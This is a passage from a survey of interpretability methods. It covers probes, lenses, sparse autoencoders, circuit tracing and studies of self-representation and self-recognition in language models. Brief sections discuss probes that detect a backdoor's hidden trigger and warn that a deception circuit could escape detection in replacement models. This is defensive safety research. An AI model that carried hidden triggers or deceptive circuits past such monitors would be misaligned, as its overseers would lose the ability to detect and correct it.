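Even a very accurate probe may detect information that the network doesn't use, because what an early layer adds to the residual stream can remain there long after the last layer that uses it. The probe may also have learned a different property that correlates with the intended one. For example, a probe for nouns might respond to how common a word is.

A powerful probe may also learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels. The activations contain nothing that corresponds to those labels, so any success comes from the probe's capacity to memorise. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. A probe that scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 percentage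 points, so its 95% is weak evidence about the network.

Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that a complex enough mapping from activations to an explanation can match even a randomly initialised network, which has learned nothing, to any causal account the researcher chooses. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, which may miss some information but can add little that isn't in the network.

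To find out whether the network uses what a probe has found, researchers can erase it. *Amnesic probing* removes the part of the activations $h$ that lies along the probe's direction $w$:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Since $\tilde h^{\top}w = 0$, the probe now gives the same reading for every input. If the network's behaviour gets worse, something along that direction mattered, though it may not have been the intended property, because of superposition. If nothing changes, the network may still have a copy of the information elsewhere. A more specific test is to copy the value along $w$ from one input into a run on another, as in the example with the years 2023 and 2024.

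A probe can work as an alarm without any of these tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues built probes for the hidden trigger from training pairs that could be as simple as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, followed by "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. They subtracted the average activations for one answer from those for the other, and the resulting direction detected the trigger even though the training pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The researchers attribute this success to how far apart the triggered and untriggered activations were, which made them separable along many directions. If they are right, the yes-or-no question is weak evidence that the direction represents danger, however well the probe works.

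### Reading activations as words

A probe can detect only properties that a researcher has thought to look for. *Lenses* avoid this limit by translating activations into tokens. A transformer's last step multiplies the final activations by a table that produces a score for every possible next token. The *logit lens* applies the same table to an earlier layer's activations, which shows which tokens would score highest if the network stopped there.

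Earlier layers may not store information in the format the table uses, so the *tuned lens* learns a separate conversion for each layer. Training makes its predictions agree with the network's final output, which can hide the intermediate steps. If a network must work out a country before naming its capital, a lens that predicts the capital at an early layer gives little help in finding the country.

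Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced the *Jacobian lens*, which measures how a small change to one layer's activations affects the final layer, on average, at the same token and later ones. Researchers have found it useful for tasks with several reasoning steps, and they can also use its directions to make causal edits. In the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, its readings were most informative between roughly 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. Each reading is a single token, so "photo" might be the start of "photoperiodism" or of another word. In August 2026, Blank and colleagues proposed a variant meant to be more faithful in the early layers.

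Other researchers train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary sentences. These *verbalisers* are the easiest tools to read, but they may also be the most misleading. Activations contain a lot of information about the prompt, so a verbaliser can reconstruct the prompt and guess a plausible answer from it. Even a correct answer might therefore reveal nothing that the researcher couldn't have guessed from the text. Barez and colleagues cite recent studies, including one by Jakkli and colleagues (2026), that found this failure severe and common in existing verbalisers.

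### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* is a smaller network that researchers train to help them understand another network. They run the original network on a large amount of text, record its activations $x$ at one layer, and train the autoencoder to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

The *encoder* calculates how active each feature is:

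$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{\text{enc}}_i\cdot x + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

The *decoder* then adds up the features' directions, each multiplied by its activity:

$$\hat x = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,W^{\text{dec}}_i$$

Training adjusts all the $W$ and $b$ values to minimise the average of this loss:

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert W^{\text{dec}}_i\rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes feature activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given input. The penalty includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making every $f_i$ tiny and every direction very long.

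The penalty also distorts the readings. Suppose a single feature is present with strength $a$ and the dictionary contains its exact direction, with length 1. The loss is then $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is smallest when $f = a-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 5$, the autoencoder reads the feature as 2.5 weaker than it is, and reads anything weaker than 2.5 as absent. Researchers call this *shrinkage*. Later designs avoid it. A *top-k* autoencoder, for instance, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest features for each token, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150.

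Early sparse autoencoders worked on small models, and it wasn't clear that they would work on large ones. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model. Many of the features were *dead*, meaning that they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens:

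| Features in the dictionary | Share dead | Features still active, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

A dictionary 32 times as large had only about 11 times as many working features. On average, fewer than 300 of them were active on a given token.

Many of the features looked meaningful. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another to discussions of brain science. Many responded to the same idea in different languages, and some also responded to pictures, although the autoencoders had seen only activations from text. To check the labels, Templeton and colleagues asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate from 0 to 3 how well each label matched the text that activated the feature. They also changed features' strengths and found that the model's output changed in ways that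 matched the labels.

This was good evidence that the method works on a large model and can find directions that affect its behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the dictionary describes how the model works. Templeton and colleagues chose their main examples because they were easy to interpret and did not present them as typical. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained, and that remainder might matter. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that the set of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to test whether the features faithfully capture the model's computation.

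### Does the dictionary belong to the network?

If a sparse autoencoder recovers features that are really in the network, training it again should produce roughly the same features. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training autoencoders with the same design and data but different random seeds, which set the starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders to maximise the total similarity between partners. Barez and colleagues, summarising the evidence on seeds, report that often fewer than half of the features stay the same.

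Common features with a clear meaning tend to reappear across dictionaries, while rare or context-dependent ones vary much more. Broad groups of related features may also persist when the individual features don't. A defender of the method can fairly say that different dictionaries divide up the same territory differently, like maps that draw district boundaries in different places. That defence holds for the claim that the network represents bridges, but not for claims about how many bridge features there are, or that a rare feature is absent because one dictionary lacks it.

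In the network of five features in two dimensions from the discussion of superposition, a dictionary can give the wrong answer even when every direction in it is correct. Suppose features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1. Their directions are 144° apart, and adding them gives exactly the direction of feature 2 with strength 0.618. An autoencoder could represent this sum as features 1 and 3, with a penalty of $2\lambda$, or as feature 2 alone, with a penalty of $0.618\lambda$. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the wrong one has the lower penalty. Directions in a large model are less crowded, but Barez and colleagues think substantial overlap is probably unavoidable there, so the same ambiguity can arise.

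Sparsity can also leave gaps in what a feature detects. Chanin and colleagues (2025) describe *feature absorption*, in which a general feature fails to respond to some inputs because a more specific feature responds instead. A feature for words that start with S might respond to most such words but not to "short", which has its own feature. The loss favors this arrangement because it reduces the sparsity penalty. If the general and specific directions are at right angles and each has strength 1, representing them with two separate features incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single combined feature reconstructs the same activations with strength $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Anyone who relied on the general feature to find words starting with S would miss "short" without any warning.

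Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem, because they often split one feature into several. Splitting can be useful, as when a feature for "bank" separates into one for investment banks and one for river banks, but it can also produce features that merely detect particular words. Researchers choose the dictionary's size, so they partly determine how fine-grained a network's features appear to be.

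Comparisons with simple probes have probably done the most to lower expectations of sparse autoencoders. On AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues (2025), probes detected given concepts better than sparse autoencoders did. Other studies have found that methods trained on labelled examples often do better than sparse autoencoders at both detecting concepts and steering a model towards them. Autoencoders that reconstruct activations more accurately don't reliably do better on such practical tasks.

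The usual reply is that the comparison is unfair to autoencoders, because a probe needs labelled examples of a concept someone already has in mind, whereas an autoencoder can find concepts nobody thought to look for. This is reasonable, but it narrows the use of autoencoders to generating hypotheses, which researchers must then test with a probe or a causal edit. Independent component analysis, an older statistical method for separating mixed signals, is an alternative for that role. Liu and Han (2026) found that it can perform about as well as autoencoders if the implementation suits the scale of neural network activations.

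The labels given to features need the same caution as the features themselves. Researchers often have a language model read the texts that most strongly activate a feature and describe what they have in common. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, lists the difficulty of validating such descriptions among the method's limitations. A description based on the strongest examples may be wrong about the weaker ones. Running the whole procedure on a network with random weights would help, because readable features found there could not reflect anything the network had learned. Barez and colleagues complain that studies often omit baselines, including random activations.

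Some researchers change the network instead of improving the dictionary. Miller and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a language model together with its autoencoder and push the dictionary's directions towards right angles with each other. Each activation then has only one description in terms of the features, which removes the ambiguity in the pentagon example. But the features describe the altered model and may not apply to the original.

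### Circuit tracing

A list of active features at one layer doesn't show how those features arose or what they cause. *Circuit tracing*, which Ameisen and colleagues published in 2025, is meant to connect features into a diagram of the computation behind one output.

The method depends on a *cross-layer transcoder*. An autoencoder reconstructs activations from themselves, but a transcoder learns to predict what an MLP will output from what goes into it, using sparse features as the intermediate step. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from the residual stream at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $z^j_{\ell}$ is the activity of feature $j$ at layer $\ell$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell'$ is

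$$\hat m_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell\le \ell'}\sum_j W^{\ell\to\ell'}_j z^j_{\ell}$$

Researchers then build a *replacement model*, which uses these predictions in place of every MLP but keeps the attention layers. For each prompt, they also fix the attention weights at the values the original model calculated, fix the factors that rescale activations between layers, and add a correction at each layer for whatever the transcoder got wrong. With all of this fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is the first feature's activity multiplied by how well its output, after passing through the attention layers, matches what the second feature responds to. If the first feature has activity 2 and the match is 0.3, it contributes 0.6. The features, joined by these contributions, form an *attribution graph*, which researchers prune until people can read it.

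The corrected replacement model reproduces the original's activations on that prompt exactly, but only because the corrections contain everything the features failed to explain. A more informative test is to run the replacement model without the corrections. For an 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token then matched the original's on only about half of the prompts, which were drawn from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Single-token agreement is a crude measure, and larger transcoders appear to do better, but a replacement model that so often makes a different prediction leaves out a good deal of the computation.

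Fixing the attention weights hides a different part of the model's computation. Many language models contain *induction heads*, attention components that continue repeated sequences. After A B C A B, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier B and raises the probability of C. An attribution graph can show information moving from the earlier C to the prediction, but it would omit how the head selects that C, which is the difficult step and the one that most needs explaining.

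Cost is a further obstacle. A transcoder for every layer of Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model from Google, took about 3,844 hours of computing on H100 graphics processors. With $L$ layers, a residual stream of width $d$ and $e$ features per dimension at each layer, Barez and colleagues give the number of parameters as

$$\frac{e\,d^2}{2}\left(L^2+3L\right)$$

For a model with the dimensions of gpt-oss-120b (36 layers and a width of 2,880), a transcoder with 32 features per dimension would have about 186 billion parameters, more than the model itself. Once researchers have trained a transcoder, they can use it on any number of prompts, but few published studies have used one so far.

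An attribution graph is therefore best treated as a detailed hypothesis. A circuit in the replacement model may not exist in the original, so testing it requires editing the original model, not only the replacement. Circuits found by other methods are also incomplete. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour it is meant to explain, and that it is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

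### Networks trained to be readable

All of these tools analyse networks that weren't trained to be understandable. It might be easier to train a network that is. An early attempt, the *softmax linear unit* of Elhage and others, made strongly active neurons suppress the others in their layer. More neurons then each responded to a single recognisable concept. But superposition remained in a form that was harder to see, because the suppressed neurons were still polysemantic and a later step in the network, which rescales activations to a standard size, could amplify their small values again.

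Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took a more drastic approach by training *weight-sparse transformers*. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the others to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until fewer than 1% of all weights were nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron in these networks receives input from only a few others, so researchers have far fewer paths to follow.

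The circuits for particular tasks became much smaller. Gao and colleagues also tested them by *mean ablation*, which replaces a component's activity with its average value so that it no longer carries information about the input. Ablating a circuit destroyed the ability it was meant to explain, while ablating everything else preserved that ability. This is stronger evidence than exists for most circuits in ordinary models. Superposition gives one reason to expect the improvement, because a neuron with so few connections has less opportunity to take part in many unrelated calculations.

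At a given size, sparser networks are easier to understand but worse at their tasks. A larger network with few nonzero weights can match a smaller one's performance with simpler circuits. However, training takes substantially more computing than usual, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The model gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many parameters. A readable small network also does not explain an existing large one, since the two may solve the same task differently.

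A milder version of the idea starts from a trained model. Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model so that each attention head drew on only a few tokens. Its performance stayed close to the original's, which suggests that much of the usual attention pattern is unnecessary for that performance, though the original model may still have used it. Attribution graphs for the modified model had fewer intermediate components and were easier to analyse.

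### Standards of evidence

Since different tools have different tests, their results are hard to compare. Researchers judge autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations, circuits by how much behaviour they preserve, and steering by how much it changes a model's output. Barez and colleagues propose asking the same five things of every method:

- *Attribution faithfulness:* whether the importance a method assigns to a component matches the effect of actually changing that component.
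- *Completeness:* how much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for.
- *Stability:* whether the finding survives a new random seed, slightly different settings or a paraphrased prompt.
- *Causal validity:* whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour.
- *Human interpretability:* whether people predict the model's behaviour or repair its errors better with the explanation than without it.

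Causal validity needs more than one number. If $M$ measures performance and $S$ is the proposed circuit, the scores for necessity and sufficiency are

$$\text{necessity} = 1-\frac{M(\text{without }S)}{M(\text{intact})},\qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{only }S)}{M(\text{intact})}$$

Sufficiency and necessity scores can differ widely for the same neurons. In the four-neuron XOR network, where either pair of neurons works without the other, each pair has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0. Researchers testing one pair would conclude that they had found the mechanism if they measured only sufficiency, and that the pair did nothing if they measured only necessity.

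These standards are demanding, and nobody has established what score should count as success on most of them. Testing a method on all five may be impractical for large models, and the human studies are slow and partly subjective. The fifth standard is still worth testing because it is the only one that directly measures whether anyone understands the network. A faithful diagram can be too complicated to help, and a simple explanation can be wrong even if it persuades every reader.

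In their survey, Barez and colleagues credit the field with extracting interpretable features, discovering circuits and making targeted changes to behaviour. They also find that current methods leave many behaviours unexplained, often fail on unfamiliar inputs and are hard to apply to the largest models. They are particularly wary of reassurance based on a replacement model, because the original network may contain a circuit for deception even if researchers find none in the replacement. They consider the belief that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer "largely untested", and recommend using interpretability alongside behavioural tests and other safeguards.

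## Finding and editing self-related representations in language models

A simple way to look for a self-model is to ask a language model about itself and see which features become active. Templeton and colleagues tried this on Claude 3 Sonnet, using the features their sparse autoencoders had found. Their questions included "What is it like to be you?" and "How do you feel?", and they discarded any feature that also responded to a question about the day's weather. The remaining features included ones for ghosts and souls, androids, being trapped, people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it, fictional characters who realise they are in a story, and AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. Another responded to statements that machines lack consciousness and emotions.

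The model's training text could explain this list, even though the list looks like a troubled self-portrait. The model learned from many stories about robots, in which people often ask the robot how it feels. A model needs these concepts to continue such stories, whether or not it represents anything about itself. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model might even use a feature for emotions to say that it has none.

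The weather question is also a weak control because it removes features that respond to any question in a chat, but not those that respond to any question about a machine's mind. Asking how a robot in a film feels would be a better comparison, because a feature that responded equally to both questions would concern robots in general. The autoencoders' dictionary might also lack a feature that appears only when the model is speaking as itself, because they learned from text that contained no conversations in the model's chat format.

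Templeton and colleagues edited a feature for dialogue and assistants that responded to many kinds of prompts in the chat format. When they set it to minus two times its highest observed value and asked the model who it was, the model's answer changed from an AI made by Anthropic to a person who was there to help. The feature therefore affects the model's self-descriptions, but it also responds to secretaries and talk-show hosts in ordinary text, so it may represent the role of assistant no matter who fills it.

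In another experiment, researchers asked the model to forget a word. It replied that it had, which is impossible for a transformer with the word still in its input. When they strengthened a feature for internal conflict, the model repeated the word and wrote that it couldn't forget it. Strengthening a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. The edits show that these features affect whether the model answers correctly, but they don't show whether it had represented its own inability all along. It could have taken the explanation from general knowledge about language models.

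### One text under three headers

Li and colleagues looked for a self-index by keeping the text the same and changing only who appeared to have written it. They used 150 short, neutral descriptions with no "I" or "you". Each description appeared in three conversations, as an assistant message in one, a user message in another and a system message in the third. In all three, a user message with a question came next. The conversations differed only in the header and any formatting the chat template adds with it, so differences in topic or tone can't explain the results.

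They write the activations at layer $\ell$ and token $i$, for a message in role $r$, as

$$h^{(r)}_{\ell,i} \approx c_{\ell,i} + \mathbf{1}[r=A]\,u_{\ell,i} + \varepsilon^{(r)}_{\ell,i}$$

Here $c$ is the content, which is the same in every role. The term $u$ is the self-index, and $\mathbf{1}[r=A]$ equals 1 for an assistant message and 0 otherwise, so the model adds $u$ only to messages in its own role. The remainder $\varepsilon$ includes whatever distinguishes a user message from a system message.

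If $u$ is large compared with the remainder, the user and system versions of a text should lie close together and the assistant version should stand apart. With $D_{US}$ for the distance between the user and system versions, and similar symbols for the other pairs, Li and colleagues calculate

$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU}+D_{AS})/2}$$

In Qwen3.8-27B, this ratio is 0.26 after the first layer, so the user and system versions are about a quarter as far from each other as from the assistant version. The vectors for the words "assistant", "user" and "system" start out almost equally far apart, with a ratio of 0.98, so the network itself creates the difference.

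Li and colleagues count a layer as carrying the self-index if the assistant version is the odd one out in at least 80% of the 75 texts they set aside for testing. A model qualifies if at least one layer in the last two-thirds of its depth meets that threshold. Of 25 open-weight models from 14 developers, 13 qualified.

Finding this in 13 of 25 models is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of three roles will usually differ most from the other two. Even if models gave their own role no special treatment, the assistant version might stand apart in about a third of them, or about eight of the 25. Requiring it to stand apart in 80% of texts doesn't help much, since the headers differ in the same way every time. A few of the 13 may therefore have qualified by chance.

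Li and colleagues also asked each model who had written the message: the model itself, the user or the system. Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 for assistant messages and at most 0.07 for the others. A model counted as recognising its own messages if its rate of "you" was at least 10 percentage points higher for assistant messages than for either other kind. Seven models did, and all seven were among the 13 with the self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, the chance of this would be

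$$\binom{13}{7}\Big/\binom{25}{7} = \frac{1{,}716}{480{,}700} \approx 0.004$$

The evidence is somewhat weaker than the calculation suggests, because it treats the seven models as independent when they include two versions of Qwen3.8 and two of gpt-oss. Some connection was also inevitable, since a network's answers could not depend on the header if its activations did not. The result still rules out the possibility that a model recognises its messages while representing the three roles as equally different from one another.

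The models that recognise their own messages vary widely in accuracy. On the texts set aside for testing, gpt-oss-120b answered "you" for 99% of assistant messages and no user messages, while EXAONE-4.0.1-32B did so for only 24% of assistant messages and 5% of user messages. The results also depend on where the message appears. Gemma-4-31B had neither the self-index nor recognition when the message opened the conversation, but had both when the message answered a user's request. In both arrangements, no model recognised its own messages without having the self-index.

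The header also changes what a model predicts as it reads the message, before it reaches any question. Li and colleagues measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and increases the more they differ. In the seven models with recognition, swapping the assistant header for another changed the predictions by a median of 5.1 times as much as swapping the user and system headers. The median ratio was 1.3 in the six models that had the self-index without recognition, and 0.46 in the other twelve. The self-index therefore looks substantial in the seven models and slight in the six.

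This isn't fully independent of the distances, since a network computes its predictions from the last layer's activations. If $\delta$ is a small difference between two versions of those activations, the divergence is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\delta$$

where $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to a change in each direction. Doubling the difference should therefore quadruple the divergence, an exponent of 2. Across the 25 models the measured exponent was 1.57, with a 95% interval from 1.25 to 2.13.

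Li and colleagues compared the header's effect with that of an ordinary word. They introduced a text as "the hospital's record" or "the school's record" and measured how much that one word changed the predictions. In the models with recognition, the median effect was only 8% of the effect of replacing the assistant header with the user header. In the models with neither property it was 81%, so changing the header had only slightly more effect than changing an ordinary word.

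Whether a model has the self-index seems to depend more on its training than on its architecture. Qwen3.8-27B has it, but Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B do not, though all three have the same architecture. Li and colleagues suggest that the self-index might arise when developers train models as agents, which have to distinguish their own actions from the results they receive. They have not yet tested this by comparing a model before and after such training.

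### Editing the self-index

To find out whether the models use the self-index, Li and colleagues edited it. At each layer they compared the activations of 75 texts under the assistant and user headers and found the eight directions along which the two versions differed most. They then tested the edit on the other 75 texts. Let $x$ be the activations for one token, $y$ the activations for the same token when the text has the other header, and $B$ a table with the eight directions as its columns. The edit is

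$$x \leftarrow x + (yB - xB)B^{\top}$$

*Removal* gives an assistant message the values that the same text has as a user message along the eight directions, and *installation* does the opposite. For example, if the assistant version has a value of 6 along one direction and the user version has a value of 1, removal lowers the assistant version by 5 along that direction. The edit changes nothing orthogonal to the eight directions, so in gpt-oss-120b it affects eight of 2,880 dimensions at each layer.

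The table shows how much of the gap between the two rates of "you" each edit closed. Values above 100% mean the edit overshot.

| Model | Rate of "you", assistant / user message | Gap closed by removal | Gap closed by installation | Gap closed by removal along eight random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, direct answer | 0.80 / 0.04 | 100% | 65% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after reasoning | 0.97 / 0.00 | 99% | 71% | 3% |
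| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 / 0.00 | 99% | 60% | −6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.99 / 0.00 | 97% | 52% | −1% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 0.41 / 0.09 | 130% | 126% | 36% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 0.24 / 0.05 | 90% | 103% | 21% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.38 / 0.00 | 100% | 9% | −2% |

Removal worked everywhere, but installation is the more convincing result. Many kinds of disturbance might stop a model from answering "you", but they are much less likely to make it claim a user's message by accident. When Li and colleagues used 64 random directions per layer instead of eight, removal still closed between 8% and 68% of the gap, while installation closed at most 9%. Installation along non-random directions closed more than half of the gap in the Qwen and gpt-oss models, but hardly any in GLM-5.3-Flash.

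The random control is also a weaker test than it may appear. Eight random directions out of thousands contain very little of the difference between the two versions, so editing along them barely changes the activations. A stricter control would change the activations by the same amount, but along directions unrelated to the role. Li and colleagues do have other evidence that their edits didn't simply damage the models. When asked for the last number in the message and for the product of two numbers, the edited models answered at least 93% of the questions correctly.

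The edits covered the question as well as the message, which raises another concern. By the time a model has processed the question, its activations might already contain the answer "you", and changing that answer would reveal little about how the model had represented the message. Li and colleagues repeated the edits on separate groups of tokens in the Qwen and gpt-oss models. The effect came mainly from the template tokens that close the message, and from layers before the last third, which suggests that the edits changed a step before the model chose its answer.

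They also built a game in which the model is never asked who wrote a message. One player, the setter, thinks of a number and the other guesses it. The system message tells a setter who has not yet received a guess to reply "Go ahead", and a guesser to reply with a number. A later message states that its writer is the setter. The model should reply "Go ahead" if that message has the assistant header and guess a number if it has the user header.

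Li and colleagues ran the game with two versions of the rules and kept only the cases in which the unedited model played correctly and passed a control question. This excluded MiMo and EXAONE, which acted as the setter almost regardless of the header. After removal, gpt-oss-120b went from always acting as the setter to never doing so. Installation raised the share of games in which gpt-oss-20b acted as the setter by 56 or 72 percentage points, depending on the rules. Random directions changed that share by at most 2 points.

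Li and colleagues emphasise that no edit moved a model's role in the wrong direction, but this was almost guaranteed, because these models already played the correct role in every trial game and could only get worse. The sizes of the effects are better evidence, and they vary a lot. When Qwen3.8-27B answered directly, removal had no effect on the game, though the same kind of edit had eliminated the answer "you". The edits leave the header itself unchanged, so later tokens can still draw on it, and the model may rely on it this way when it plays.

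### Whether an assigned role is a self

Li and colleagues consider seven other explanations for their results. The edits and the game address four of them: that the models don't use the directions, that the directions matter for only one question, that editing damages how the models read the message, and that editing damages computation in general. The fifth is that any two roles would differ this much, but the user and system headers exceeded ordinary words by a similar margin in models with and without the self-index, so a difference between roles is not enough to produce the self-index. The sixth is training on a chat template, which is not enough either, because the twelve models without the self-index also had that training.

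The remaining explanation is that the models respond to formatting that templates add only to assistant messages. This objection is stronger for Qwen3.8-27B than the main results suggest. Its template puts an empty reasoning block before each earlier reply. When Li and colleagues left the block out and had the model answer directly, the assistant version was distinct at only 9 of 64 layers, all early, and the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10. By their definition, the model no longer had a self-index. When the model reasoned first, it still had one, and the rate of "you" was 0.63.

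Li and colleagues reply that installation makes the model claim a user message as its own, though user messages have none of this formatting, and that two other models have the self-index even though their templates don't add it. They also hid the extra tokens from later positions in the gpt-oss models, which weakened recognition only moderately (from 0.77 to 0.61 in the smaller model). So the formatting is probably one of the cues that produce the self-index, and in Qwen3.8-27B it is sometimes the crucial one. This makes the representation sensitive to details unrelated to who wrote the message, but it doesn't make the representation unreal.

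The word "self" is harder to defend, because the mark depends on the header, and Li and colleagues supplied all the messages. In ordinary use the header nearly always matches the writer, since a chatbot's only record of what it wrote is the text under the assistant headers. But the comparison with a cricket is loose, because a separate program adds a model's headers. A cricket's own nervous system sends the suppressing signal together with the command to chirp, so the signal depends on the cricket's action.

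"Own-role mark" would be a more accurate name. The mark fits the minimal sense of a self-model because it carries information about which participant the model is, and the model uses that information. Researchers could learn more by having a model write the user's side of a conversation and checking whether the mark follows the header or the writer. The study is a preprint from October 2026, but Li and colleagues have released their code and data, so others could run this test fairly easily.

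### Recognising text the model really wrote

In an earlier paper, *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) had a small chat model write summaries and continuations of texts, then showed it these and the human equivalents and asked directly whether it had written each one. A trial counted as correct if the model gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the human one, so guessing would score 50%. The chat model scored 57%, 61%, 52% and 66% on four collections of text, and the 52% was not distinguishable from chance. The base model, which had no chat training, scored about 50% on all four.

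Superficial cues can inflate such scores. When the model had to choose which of two texts was its own, it used length, because its own texts were often longer. After Ackerman and Panickssery equalized the lengths, the model could still distinguish its texts from human ones, but mostly not from those of other chat models. It may therefore have learned to recognize chatbot writing in general rather than its own.

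They then looked for a direction behind these judgments. Using pairs in which the model had judged both texts correctly, they subtracted the average activations for human texts from those for the model's own texts, then removed the parts related to particular answer words such as "A", "yes" or "me". Adding this direction at a middle layer could make the model claim to have written every text, and subtracting it could make the model deny having written any. Adding it only to the tokens of the text being judged also changed the answer. Removing the direction reduced the share of texts the model claimed from about 50% to under 30%.

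This is good evidence that the direction affects claims of authorship, but weaker evidence that it represents authorship. Claims fell whether or not the model had written the text. When Ackerman and Panickssery removed the direction from the texts, the model became less confident in the correct answer in only 53% to 58% of trials, where 50% would mean no effect. The texts that activated the direction most were cheerful and conversational, and those at the other extreme were unpleasant or technical. Chat training encourages the first style and discourages the second, so the direction could largely represent style. It had some connection with identity, though, since adding the direction could also make the model claim to be something it was not.

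Later results are mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Davidson and colleagues, who found no consistent self-recognition because models chose the answer they considered best. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that ten models performed close to chance when asked which of the ten had written a text. When asked only whether they had written it themselves, most scored below 90%, which is what a model would score by always answering "no" if one text in ten were its own.

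A model can answer wrongly even when its activations contain the relevant information. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), simple classifiers, or probes, could separate model-written from human-written news summaries using activations from almost any layer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared such probes with the models' own answers about whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The probes separated the texts well, but the answers did not, and often ranked human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Chat training made the answers worse on average.

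Laubrock also tested commercial models on short chat messages, some of which the models had written to sound like a person. GPT-5.4 labeled at most 7% of its own messages as AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. Claude's figure understates its ability to distinguish the messages. When Laubrock ranked them by Claude's confidence ratings, Claude scored between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt, where 0.5 is chance. Claude could partly distinguish the messages but had a very high threshold for answering "AI". Because a high threshold can produce a low rate of claims, experiments on self-recognition need to measure the threshold separately from the ability to distinguish messages.

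G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, avoided questions altogether and measured how certain a model's next-token predictions were. Their measure is the *entropy* of the predictions,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v\log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. It is zero when one token is certain and higher when many are plausible. Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and then each model read all the answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. That rules out the possibility that one model's text was just easier for everyone to predict.

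The experiment also tested authorship and the header separately, and in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct each lowered the entropy independently. The base version had about the same entropy on its own text as on other models' text. G. and Lindsey then followed OLMo-3 32B through its training. After fine-tuning on example answers, it had lower entropy on its own text only under the assistant header. After preference tuning, it also had lower entropy on its own text under the user header and with no header.

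G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition, but familiarity could explain much of it. A model tends to write tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text rarely contains tokens it would rate as surprising. G. and Lindsey found that the network represents how surprising the latest token was, and that editing this representation changes the entropy of the next prediction. A model with this mechanism would become more certain when reading its own text even if nothing in it represented "I wrote this". They also found that models can report when someone else has written the start of their reply, but these explicit reports depend on a different mechanism.

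### The Assistant as a direction

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, compared the default persona of chat models, usually called the Assistant, with other characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote instructions for 275 roles, including a consultant, a pirate and a ghost, and had each model answer 240 questions in each role under five versions of the instructions. They used a second model to discard answers that didn't fit the role, then averaged the activations over the rest to get one vector per role, or two if the model sometimes played the role fully and sometimes only in part.

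They then calculated the direction along which these vectors varied most. In all three models it ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default Assistant lay almost at the end of this direction, but near the middle of the range on the other main directions. Lu and colleagues defined the *Assistant Axis* more simply, as the average activations of the default Assistant minus the average of the $n$ vectors for fully played roles:

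$$v = \bar h_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac1n\sum_{r=1}^{n}\bar h_r$$

This direction was close to the direction of greatest variation in every model. The choice of roles probably influenced both directions, because including many ghosts and prophets strengthens the contrast between fantastic and professional roles. A list of only office workers might have given a different main direction.

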